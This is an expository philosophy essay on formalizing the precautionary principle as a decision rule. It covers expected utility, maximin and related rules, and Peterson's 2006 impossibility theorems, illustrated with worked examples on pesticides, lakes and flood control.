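# The precautionary principle as a formal decision rule, and the impossibility theorems against it

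## What it means to state precaution as a decision rule

The precautionary principle is a principle of risk management which holds that people should act against a possible catastrophe, usually one that threatens human health or the environment, before scientists have settled whether the danger is real. The usual summary is "better safe than sorry". International treaties have contained versions of it since the 1980s, and both sides cite it in disputes over climate change, nuclear energy, new drugs and other new technologies.

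Decision theory studies which preferences and choices are reasonable. It offers one way to make the precautionary principle exact, by stating it as a decision rule that determines which of the available acts an agent may choose. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that this cannot work. He proved that several precise versions of precaution conflict with other conditions on choice that many decision theorists find hard to give up. His proofs and the replies to them depend on a few definitions and on a gap in the official statements of the principle.

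### Two official statements

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the wording that philosophers quote most. Under this principle, if the damage might be "serious or irreversible", governments may not cite missing scientific proof as grounds for delaying "cost-effective" steps to protect the environment.

Six years later, a meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, produced a more demanding statement. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the 32 participants agreed that people should take "precautionary measures" against any activity that poses "threats of harm" to the environment or to people's health, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The activity's proponent, not the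 public, bears the burden of proof, and the process must include examining "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

Suppose a government has to decide whether farmers may use a new pesticide that would raise yields but, on thin evidence, might poison people. Under Principle 15, lack of proof of harm is not an argument against a ban. But the principle does not settle whether a ban is "cost-effective", which is roughly what the two sides disagree about. A minister could weigh costs and benefits by their probabilities and allow the pesticide, or consider only the worst case and ban it, and comply with Principle 15 either way. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, argues more generally that Principle 15 is close to a truism, and vague enough to fit every plausible decision rule, including rules that conflict with one another. It is close to a truism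 because no reasonable rule would require full certainty before recommending cheap protection against grave damage.

The text has some political value, because regulators did in the past treat missing proof as a reason to wait. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the link between asbestos and lung disease as an example. But rejecting that bad argument does not determine which of two acts to choose.

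The Wingspread text calls for action but does not specify which action, since a ban, a dose limit, a warning label and a further trial are all "precautionary measures". The burden-of-proof clause specifies who must supply evidence, but not how much is enough. The clause on alternatives requires a list of possible acts without requiring that they be ranked.

What would fill the gap? The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose 2014 account Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, summarises, treats every specific version of the principle as having three parts: a knowledge condition, a harm condition and a recommended precaution. One formulation that Steel considers has all three. If there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe, then people should phase the activity out or significantly restrict it. This is much nearer to a decision rule, though "phase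 out or restrict" still covers more than one act. (Some philosophers take precaution to be a rule about evidence or procedure instead, and for them the gap is no defect.)

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice with a table. The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world that the agent does not control, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) uses the pesticide case with the three outcomes below. The two states are the simplest ones that would produce those outcomes.

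| | The pesticide is harmless to people | The pesticide is poisonous to people |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | Crops improved | Crops improved, and 1,000 deaths a year |
| Do not use it | Crops not improved | Crops not improved |

Formally, an act is a function from states to outcomes, a treatment that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954. A decision rule needs a ranking of the acts. The basic relation is weak preference, which means that the agent takes act X to be at least as good as act Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other.

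Three conditions on this ranking matter for everything that follows.

*Completeness* requires the agent to rank any two acts as better, worse or equally good. It is the least secure of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must have a view on how these compare. Many philosophers think rationality constrains only the comparisons people actually make.

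*Transitivity* requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose someone finds Y at least as good as X and Z at least as good as Y, but strictly prefers X to Z. If she starts with X, she should be willing to swap it for Y, then swap Y for Z, and then pay a dollar to swap Z for X. She ends up with X again but a dollar poorer, though every swap agreed with her preferences. The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects the requirement, arguing that different features can matter in different comparisons, so nothing guarantees a consistent order. With three cars, for example, speed might matter between the first and second, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, and most decision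 theorists side with him.

*Dominance* requires that if one act's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act is not ranked below the second. This does not settle the pesticide case, because spraying is better in the first column and worse in the second. If the pesticide did nothing for crops, not spraying would be at least as good in both columns, and a rule that ranked spraying higher would violate dominance.

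### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The table doesn't show how likely each column is, and precaution is supposed to matter most when that is unclear. Under *risk*, the agent knows the probabilities, as in a fair lottery. Under *uncertainty*, she doesn't know them but can still judge some things more likely than others. Stefánsson gives the example of a planner considering solar geoengineering to reduce global warming. She may have good reason to think that it would make a climate catastrophe less likely, and that such a new intervention would make some unforeseen harm more likely, without being able to put a number on either likelihood.

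Stefánsson assumes that the likelihood ranking is transitive, that nothing ranks below an impossible event, and that an event that is certain to happen ranks strictly above an impossible one. He also assumes that adding the same third possibility to both sides of a comparison does not change it, provided that possibility excludes each of the other two. For example, if horse A is at least as likely to win as horse B, then "A or C wins" is at least as likely as "B or C wins". He does not require that the agent can compare every pair of events. Even if the agent can, these conditions do not guarantee that some assignment of numerical probabilities fits the ranking.

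An agent in complete *ignorance* can make no likelihood comparisons at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead uses "ignorance" for cases where people do not know the full list of possible outcomes. Someone in that position could still make rough likelihood judgements about the outcomes she does know. Boyer-Kassem reports that the policy scholars Andy Stirling and David Gee think precaution has a decisive role exactly where the full list is unknown, and that they cite the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

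The distinction limits which cases a theorem covers. Stefánsson's results, for instance, apply to uncertainty but not to complete ignorance, though he adds that people are almost never completely ignorant.

### Expected utility and continuity

Under risk the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. For each act, multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up:

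EU(X) = Σ P(s) · u(X(s)), summing over the states s.

Suppose improved crops have a utility of 1, unimproved crops have a utility of 0, and improved crops with 1,000 deaths a year have a utility of −9,999. If the probability that the pesticide is poisonous is 1 in 1,000, the expected utility of using it is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−9,999) = −9. Not using it has an expected utility of 0, so maximizing expected utility keeps the pesticide off the market. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected utility of using it is 0.9, and the rule favours spraying. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability is 1 in 10,000.

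Assigning a utility of −9,999 means judging that a 1 in 10,000 chance of the deaths exactly cancels the gain from better crops in the other 9,999 cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive utilities from a person's attitudes to gambles in this way.

A ranking of outcomes alone cannot replace such numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, the 5 can be changed to 10 without changing that order, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

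Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit the expected utility rule if and only if they satisfy four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, is that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change their order. The fourth, continuity, is the one that conflicts with precaution. Under continuity, if A is the worst of three outcomes and C is the best, there is some probability p such that a gamble giving A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as getting the remaining outcome, B, for certain. If C is strictly better than B, p must be above zero. So however bad A is, the chance of getting C instead of B can compensate for a small enough risk of A.

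Many people object that they would not accept any chance of death in exchange for $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. This reply seems good when the risk is one person's death, but less clearly so when it is the collapse of a society, where there is no everyday habit to appeal to. A defender of precaution may say that a catastrophe on that scale is different in kind.

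### The line between catastrophes and other outcomes

To state precaution as a decision rule, a defender needs to draw a line between catastrophic outcomes, which Peterson calls "fatal", and all others. The rule gives the catastrophic outcomes special treatment and weighs ordinary losses in the usual way.

Without a threshold for how serious a harm must be, the principle applies to almost every act, since almost any act might harm someone. The Wingspread text has this problem because it covers "threats of harm" of any size. Principle 15 does better by requiring "serious or irreversible" damage, although Stefánsson notes that some irreversible damage may not be serious. By Boyer-Kassem's account, Peterson needs no exact threshold and allows a vague zone in which outcomes are neither fatal nor non-fatal; in the formal argument, "fatal" only marks a cut-off. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty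 and Incommensurability*, cautions that drawing such a line in a substantive way makes strong assumptions about how well people can measure the badness of outcomes. A ranking of outcomes does not by itself show where catastrophe starts.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem states that no rule can satisfy every condition on a given list. The definitions above are enough to prove a small one. Strict caution is the condition that any act with no chance of catastrophe is strictly better than any act with some chance of it. Take a catastrophe, an ordinary outcome and a strictly better ordinary outcome. Continuity implies that some gamble between the catastrophe and the better outcome is exactly as good as getting the ordinary outcome for certain, and that this gamble has a nonzero chance of catastrophe. Strict caution implies that the certain outcome is strictly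 better than the gamble. These two implications contradict each other, so no rule satisfies both continuity and strict caution.

Each condition can be satisfied on its own. Expected utility satisfies continuity, and a rule that compares chances of catastrophe first and considers ordinary goods only to break ties satisfies strict caution. The proof does not show which condition to drop. Someone who thinks rationality requires continuity will conclude that strict caution is irrational, while someone certain of strict caution will conclude that continuity is too strong. Stefánsson says explicitly that his own results allow both readings. One can also take a theorem to identify situations where precaution should not apply, or question the proof's technical assumptions.

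Hardly anyone defends strict caution, so this simple theorem applies to few people's views. A more effective theorem has to use a condition that defenders of precaution would find hard to reject. Peterson therefore looked for minimal conditions that any sensible version of the principle should imply. This reasoning is sound, because a principle that implies something false is itself false, but much of the dispute is then about whether the principle really implies the condition.

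A different objection is that precaution contradicts itself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Allowing a pesticide might poison people, but banning it might cut harvests and leave people hungry, so the strong version forbids both. This contradiction doesn't depend on transitivity or continuity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that most formulations require a severe danger, and that the harms from acting and from not acting are typically not equally balanced. Munthe sensibly concludes that the paradox rules out some versions, and that a sound version must avoid it.

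Rewording the principle can therefore meet Sunstein's charge. Peterson's 2006 paper, "The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent", argues that precaution is inconsistent with other conditions on good decisions, as Boyer-Kassem observes, although its title suggests a complaint like Sunstein's. A defender can accept such a proof and keep the principle by giving up one of the other conditions.

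## Maximin as the first formal version of precaution, 1950s to 2006

Decision theorists had an exact rule for cautious choice, *maximin*, decades before governments wrote precaution into treaties. Under maximin, an agent chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed it for playing against an intelligent opponent, and in the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to choices without an opponent.

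Extending maximin from games to choice under uncertainty needs an argument. In *Individual decision making under uncertainty* (1957), Luce and Raiffa distinguish games, where a player knows what the others want and expects them to pursue it, from choices among acts whose merits depend on an unknown "state of nature". An opponent who profits from a player's losses gives the player a reason to plan for the worst, and that reason is absent when the unknown is the weather. Even so, Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, recalls that most theorists favoured maximin or one of its relatives for choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s until the mid-1950s, when expected utility began to displace them.

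### Three rules on one table

Two other rules from the same period also use no probabilities. One is *minimax regret*, which Sinn (1980) credits to Niehans (1948) and Savage (1951). An act's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best act in that state. The agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the other rule in 1951. Under the *Hurwicz criterion* the agent picks a weight w between 0 and 1, which expresses how optimistic she is, and chooses the act with the highest score:

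H(X) = w · (best outcome of X) + (1 − w) · (worst outcome of X).

With w = 0 this is maximin. With w = 1 it is *maximax*, under which only the best outcome counts.

Suppose the government with the new pesticide has a third option, approving it for only some crops, and the utilities are as follows. The last three columns show the results of the three rules, with w = 0.7 for Hurwicz.

| | Harmless | Poisonous | Worst outcome | Hurwicz score | Largest regret |
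|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve for all crops | 10 | −10 | −10 | **4** | 10 |
| Approve for some crops | 6 | −4 | −4 | 3 | **4** |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 10 |

Maximin leads to a ban. Minimax regret leads to partial approval, because a ban would have a regret of 10 if the pesticide were harmless, and full approval would have a regret of 10 if it were poisonous. The Hurwicz criterion leads to full approval at this weight, to partial approval if w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and to a ban if w is below 0.4.

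Much of this disagreement disappears if the harm is catastrophic. If the two negative numbers are multiplied by 100, all three rules lead to a ban unless w is above about 0.985. But maximin still needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, whereas the other two rules need utilities whose differences are meaningful.

### Why only the extremes count

Maximin ignores everything but the worst outcome, and the Hurwicz criterion ignores everything between the worst and the best. This looks like a crude simplification, but Hurwicz proved that it follows from conditions that seem natural for someone who knows nothing about the likelihoods. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of the theorem, which Hurwicz later reworked with the economist Kenneth Arrow. The ranking of acts has to meet four conditions:

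- It is transitive, and every act is as good as itself.
- It respects dominance, and an act that is better in every state ranks strictly higher.
- Relabelling the states makes no difference. Only the utilities matter, not which state yields which.
- Merging makes no difference. If neither of two acts gives different results in two states, treating those states as one does not change how the acts compare.

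The merging condition reflects the idea that an ignorant agent has no reason to prefer one way of dividing the world into states over another. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) therefore does not presuppose a fixed list of states. An agent who treats all states as equally likely violates the merging condition. If she distinguishes rain from no rain, she gives rain a probability of one half, but if she distinguishes light rain, heavy rain and no rain, she gives it a probability of two thirds.

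The proof represents each act as a list of its utilities in three states. The acts (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) each have the same utility in the first two states, so those states can be merged, leaving (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in the labels of the states, so they are equally good, and so are the original acts. Relabelling the states also turns (10, 10, 0) into (0, 10, 10), so those two acts are equally good. By transitivity, (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good. By dominance, (0, 5, 10) is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so it is as good as both, and the middle outcome has no effect.

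This conclusion is strange, because (0, 10, 10) is better than (0, 0, 10) in one state and worse in none. Strengthening dominance to require that such an act rank strictly higher makes the conditions contradict one another. So in 1951, plausible conditions on choice under complete ignorance were already close to an impossibility theorem.

### The job in Chicago

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, and he has them choose by maximin. Harsanyi objected to this in 1975, arguing that maximin is not a rational rule even in everyday life.

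In Harsanyi's example, a New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job she would have to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He attributes this problem to maximin's violation of continuity.

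The example is effective against maximin as a general rule, but the New Yorker knows that plane crashes are rare, so the example doesn't show what she should do if she had no idea how often planes crash. Harsanyi would probably not accept this distinction, because on the Bayesian view he defends, a rational agent always has some probabilities. He grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but he thinks this happens only when it yields about as much expected utility as maximizing expected utility would. A defender of maximin needs a case where the two rules lead to different choices and the maximin choice still looks right.

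### Hansson's proposal and the dying lake

Environmental policy seemed a likely place to find such cases. *The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson 1997) treated maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and examined how well it performs. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke had argued in 1993 for the obvious competitor, minimax regret, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the example Hansson used to compare them. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die either way. The treatment will harm land animals that drink the water. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the harm to animals −5.

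| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Minimax regret leads to treatment. Maximin leads to doing nothing, because the worst outcome of treatment is both a dead lake and poisoned animals. The Hurwicz criterion also leads to doing nothing, at any weight, because doing nothing has both a better best outcome and a better worst outcome. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer here, since precaution means avoiding the worst case.

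He may not be right. The threat of the lake's death prompted the decision, and only treatment with iron acetate might prevent it. An official who followed the Wingspread statement would presumably call that treatment the precautionary measure, but maximin rules it out because it might fail.

Hansson himself lists several limits of the rule. Precaution must be symmetrical, counting the dangers of a protective measure in the same way as the dangers it is meant to prevent. Outcomes must be comparable in value, or nobody can say which is worst. The answer depends on which scenarios count as possible. Far-fetched ones have to be left out, and he finds it difficult to draw that line on principle. The answer also depends on how narrowly people frame the decision, and many locally cautious choices may add up to an incautious whole.

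### When the remedy is also dangerous

Hansson's demand for symmetry is closely related to Sunstein's complaint that a strong precautionary principle forbids the remedies it requires. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein supports the complaint with the American dispute over arsenic in drinking water. Keeping the legal limit of 50 parts per billion might, in the worst case, cause more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering it to the proposed 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives.

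Spending on that scale may itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates ranging from one death per $7 million of regulatory cost to one per $50 million. At one death per $7 million, $200 million could cause about 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher costs would drive people to highly contaminated private wells. If the principle rules out any step that carries a small risk of significant harm, it rules out both limits.

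Sunstein finds the same pattern elsewhere. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones, and a country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

Maximin avoids this problem because it compares options by their worst cases, so it does not forbid all of them. On the arsenic figures just given, the worst case is over 100 deaths under the old limit and about 30 under the new one, so maximin favours the new limit. That may be the wrong decision, and the calculation ignores the wells.

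Sunstein considers other replies. One is that in some disputes a single risk clearly outweighs the rest, as defenders of climate policy say about warming. He agrees that this can be so, but says that whoever argues in this way is already balancing risks against each other. Another is that the principle corrects officials who neglect distant dangers. He accepts this as a practical defence in some settings, though not where environmental values are on both sides, as with nuclear power. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, reject the charge that precaution is absolutist. They argue that it is no vaguer than other decision principles, and that elaboration and practice can make it precise. (The second author is the same Martin Peterson who later proved the theorems against it.)

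Maximin also leads to another form of paralysis if every conceivable catastrophe counts. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report Neil Manson's argument against a principle that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Manson models his argument on a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God as a protection against eternal suffering, but for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe for that reason. Likewise, any precaution might conceivably end in catastrophe. Every act then has a catastrophic worst case, and maximin either ranks all acts as equal or ranks them by how bad their imagined disasters are.

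The obvious fix is to ask for some evidence before a threat counts. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence the principle requires, the less it applies to the unsettled science it was meant for.

### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) keeps maximin but restricts it to special circumstances. Rawls had never recommended the rule for all choices. He called it a rule of thumb and listed three features that make it plausible. Gardiner adopts them and adds the last of these four conditions:

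- The decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The acts that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) quotes an example from Gardiner. Under option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. All four conditions hold if you cannot say how likely each outcome is, the threat is credible, and $100 means little to you. Choosing B then seems obviously right.

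The job in Chicago does not meet two of these conditions, because the New Yorker knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about what she would gain. Gardiner's principle therefore does not require her to stay at home, and Harsanyi's counterexample does not apply to it.

Climate change is a harder case. Gardiner argues that it meets the conditions for maximin because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, warming may be catastrophic, and the costs of stabilizing emissions, though large, are manageable. Sunstein rejects the last claim. Following maximin would require very large spending immediately, raise energy prices, and probably increase poverty and unemployment, and he finds it implausible that governments care little about these losses. He raises the same objection to using maximin to eliminate the worst cases of pandemics and artificial intelligence.

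The economist Jonathan Aldred relaxes the condition on gains by reading it as a claim about incommensurability, that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain can outweigh them. The gains may then be large and still not matter. But accepting this reading comes close to denying continuity, which is what Harsanyi said was wrong with maximin. If the gains must instead be small, the principle risks being trivial, since hardly anyone would refuse to pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe.

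Another dispute is whether Gardiner has found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better.

### Sunstein's limited defence of maximin

Sunstein himself came to defend maximin within limits, including in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend removing them. Harsanyi had conceded this overlap.

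The 2024 article is mainly about cases without probabilities. Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes the agent has probabilities, which these cases rule out by definition. He accepts a version of the objection when the agent knows a range for the probability of disaster, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. By contrast, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that avoidance of risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities.

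Sunstein's own test depends on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the agent loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin, the agent chooses the first. Sunstein would agree if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the step from 10 to 15 is large. He would also allow a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits but at worst would lose $10 million, although under maximin the government would have to ban it.

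This is sensible advice, but it gives up maximin's advantage of requiring only a ranking of outcomes. Sunstein's version also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. He also sees a problem with repeated use. A society that spends heavily to eliminate one potentially catastrophic hazard of unknown probability may have nothing left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic and have a 90% chance of happening.

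### Ties between unequal risks

Sunstein thinks cases with no information at all about likelihood are rare. Regulators can often at least give a range for the chance of catastrophe, such as 1% to 5%. Maximin does not use this information, even when it is the only difference between two acts.

Suppose a government is choosing between two reactor designs with the same cost and output. One would melt down only in an earthquake larger than any in the region's history, and the other only in a heavy winter storm. The worst outcome of each is a meltdown, so they tie under maximin. They also tie under the Hurwicz criterion, since their best outcomes are the same, and under minimax regret, since the largest regret in each case is the difference between a meltdown and normal operation. They tie even under *leximin*, which refines maximin by breaking ties with the second-worst outcome, because the two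 designs have the same outcomes in different states. All these rules satisfy the relabelling condition from Hurwicz's theorem. That condition is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how likely the earthquake and the storm are, but almost everyone has some idea.

When protection costs money, maximin can rank it below doing nothing, rather than equal to it. A levee might cut the chance of a flood from nine in ten to one in ten, but the worst outcome with the levee is a flood plus the bill for building it. Under maximin the town should not build the levee, for the same reason that Hansson's authorities should leave the lake alone.

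Some later theorists take likelihood into account by applying maximin to expected utilities over a set of probabilities. A simpler remedy is to compare the acts by how likely they are to lead to catastrophe. This does not require numerical probabilities, since anyone who judges a heavy storm more likely than an unprecedented earthquake can rank the two reactors. Peterson's 2006 theorems are about rules of this kind.

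## Peterson's two impossibility theorems, 2006

In a 2006 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Peterson gives four formal statements of precaution and proves two theorems against them. The definitions and proofs below follow later restatements by Boyer-Kassem, Stefánsson and Stewart, not Peterson's appendix.

Peterson uses the usual table of acts, states and outcomes, with qualitative likelihoods in place of probabilities. The letters a, b and so on stand for ordinary outcomes, of which a is the best. The letters p, q and so on stand for catastrophic outcomes, of which p is the least bad. Peterson writes an act as a list of its possible outcomes and repeats an outcome to make it more likely. The act [a, b, p²] is more likely to lead to p than [a, b, p] is, because two states lead to p instead of one. Stefánsson explains that if p stands for a thousand deaths, p² means two ways for a thousand people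 to die, not two thousand deaths.

### From PP(α) to PP(δ)

Peterson starts with a blunt version of precaution, PP(α). It has two clauses. If one act is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, the less dangerous act is strictly better. If both are equally likely to end in catastrophe, they are equally good. With L(X) for the likelihood that act X ends in some catastrophe or other:

- if L(X) < L(Y), then X ≻ Y;
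- if L(X) = L(Y), then X ∼ Y.

Here ≻ means "is strictly better than", ∼ means "is exactly as good as", and ≽ means "is at least as good as". The values of L are positions in a ranking and need not be numbers. PP(α) does not apply to a pair of acts if neither could end in catastrophe.

PP(α) has some obvious defects. It ranks an act with a 1% chance of destroying a country above one with a 2% chance of destroying a town, because it ignores how bad the catastrophes are. It also requires choosing an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe over one with a two-in-a-billion chance, however much worse that act is in other respects. Even when the risks are large, it requires giving up any amount of ordinary goods to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10.001% to 10%.

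The last of Peterson's versions, PP(δ), drops the clause about equal likelihoods and adds a proviso for each of these defects. An act less likely to lead to catastrophe is strictly better than one more likely to, provided that:

1. the two catastrophes are equally bad,
2. neither is negligibly unlikely, and
3. the difference in likelihood is sufficiently large.

The second proviso is a form of the *de minimis* principle, which allows people to ignore a risk whose probability is below some threshold. Boyer-Kassem notes that regulatory agencies use this principle, and that without it any far-fetched possibility might call for precaution. Peterson deliberately left "negligibly", "sufficiently" and "fatal" vague.

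Two versions, PP(β) and PP(γ), fall in between. Boyer-Kassem reports that each implies PP(δ), so each is at least as demanding. Most likely PP(β) has only the proviso about equally bad catastrophes and PP(γ) adds the one about negligible likelihoods, since the provisos appear in that order in PP(δ). This would also fit Peterson's *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007), a short article for biologists in which the precaution condition has only the equal-badness proviso. A theorem against PP(δ) also applies to any version that implies it, whatever its exact wording.

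PP(δ) leaves out some cases that any real precautionary principle would cover. It applies only when both acts have a more than negligible chance of catastrophe, so it does not rank a ban with no chance of catastrophe above an approval with a 30% chance. It also does not clearly cover acts that could each end in several different catastrophes, and Stefánsson and Stewart both treat it as a special case for acts with a single catastrophic outcome each. These gaps do not weaken Peterson's argument, because a condition that covers fewer cases should be harder for an advocate of the principle to deny.

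### The other conditions

Two of the conditions that Peterson sets against precaution are standard.

*Dominance.* If X(s) ≽ Y(s) in every state s, then Y is not strictly better than X. Peterson's example is a pill that may or may not cure you, has no side effects, and is already paid for. You do at least as well by taking it whether or not it works, so you should take it. (His 2007 wording is somewhat stronger, since an act that is also strictly better in some state has to be strictly preferred.)

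*Total order* requires that for any two acts, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (completeness), and that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z (transitivity). Peterson's statement also includes "asymmetric", which has caused some confusion. Stewart points out that a total order in the mathematical sense allows no ties between different acts, but PP(α) and Peterson's proof both use ties, so he takes Peterson to mean a complete and transitive ranking that allows them.

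The other two conditions concern likelihood.

*Covariance.* Other things being equal, in Peterson's words, "the less likely a bad outcome is to occur, the better". More exactly, suppose act X leads to outcome x in event E and to outcome y in event F, where y is strictly better than x and E is more likely than F. Let X′ be the same act with x and y swapped. Then X′ ≻ X. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies this condition, because the swap raises expected utility by

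(P(E) − P(F)) · (u(y) − u(x)),

and both factors are positive.

*The trade-off condition*, which Peterson calls "Archimedes". Take an act with some risk of catastrophe, and make its ordinary prospects worse by shifting likelihood from a better ordinary outcome to a worse one. Under the trade-off condition, some nonnegligible reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe makes up for this exactly. Peterson illustrates it with medical outcomes. If fever becomes more likely relative to headache, things are slightly worse, but a lower likelihood of death can compensate. Stefánsson states the condition in the opposite direction, with better ordinary prospects making up for a higher likelihood of catastrophe. In the list notation, there are some numbers j, k and m for which

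[a, b, p] ∼ [aʲ, bᵏ, pᵐ],

where both a and p are more likely on the right than on the left.

Boyer-Kassem adapts a numerical example from Steel. An act can lead to a gain of +10, +5, −5 or −10, each with a probability of 25%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the expected gain by 0.5. Then moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by 0.5, which makes the act as good as it was before.

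Peterson imposes the condition on the grounds that even advocates of precaution must admit that "to some extent, both the likelihood and the desirability of an outcome matter". This claim is weaker than the trade-off condition. Someone who let ordinary goods matter only when two acts are equally dangerous would agree that likelihood and desirability both matter to some extent, but would violate the condition.

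### The first theorem

Peterson's first theorem is that no ranking of acts satisfies PP(α), covariance, dominance and total order together. The proof requires two catastrophes, one worse than the other, such as a flood p that kills a thousand people and a flood q that kills a hundred thousand. Suppose a government is choosing between two flood-control plans, X and Y.

| | State 1 (7%) | State 2 (3%) | State 3 (90%) |
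|---|---|---|---|
| X | p: 1,000 deaths | q: 100,000 deaths | No flood |
| Y | q: 100,000 deaths | p: 1,000 deaths | No flood |

X and Y both lead to catastrophe only in states 1 and 2. The likelihood of catastrophe is therefore 10% for both, so X ∼ Y by the second clause of PP(α).

Y leads to the worse flood in state 1 and to the lesser flood in state 2, and state 1 is more likely. Swapping the two floods turns Y into X, so X ≻ Y by covariance. But X ∼ Y means that Y is at least as good as X, which contradicts X ≻ Y.

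The percentages only make the example easier to follow. The argument uses nothing except that state 1 is more likely than state 2, so it works for a planner who has no probabilities. It also doesn't use dominance, completeness or transitivity, all of which Stewart drops in his generalization of the theorem. He says that dropping them helps to isolate the source of the inconsistency.

The impossibility comes from the second clause of PP(α). Without it, PP(α) does not rank X and Y, since neither is more likely to end in catastrophe. One rule satisfies the first clause and all the other conditions of the theorem. It ranks acts by their total probability of catastrophe, lower being better, and breaks ties by expected utility. This ranking is complete and transitive. It satisfies dominance, because an act that is at least as good in every state cannot have a higher probability of catastrophe,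 and if the probabilities are equal, it cannot have a lower expected utility. It also satisfies covariance. If the swap exchanges two catastrophes, or two ordinary outcomes, the probability of catastrophe stays the same and expected utility rises. If it exchanges a more likely catastrophe with a less likely ordinary outcome, the probability of catastrophe falls.

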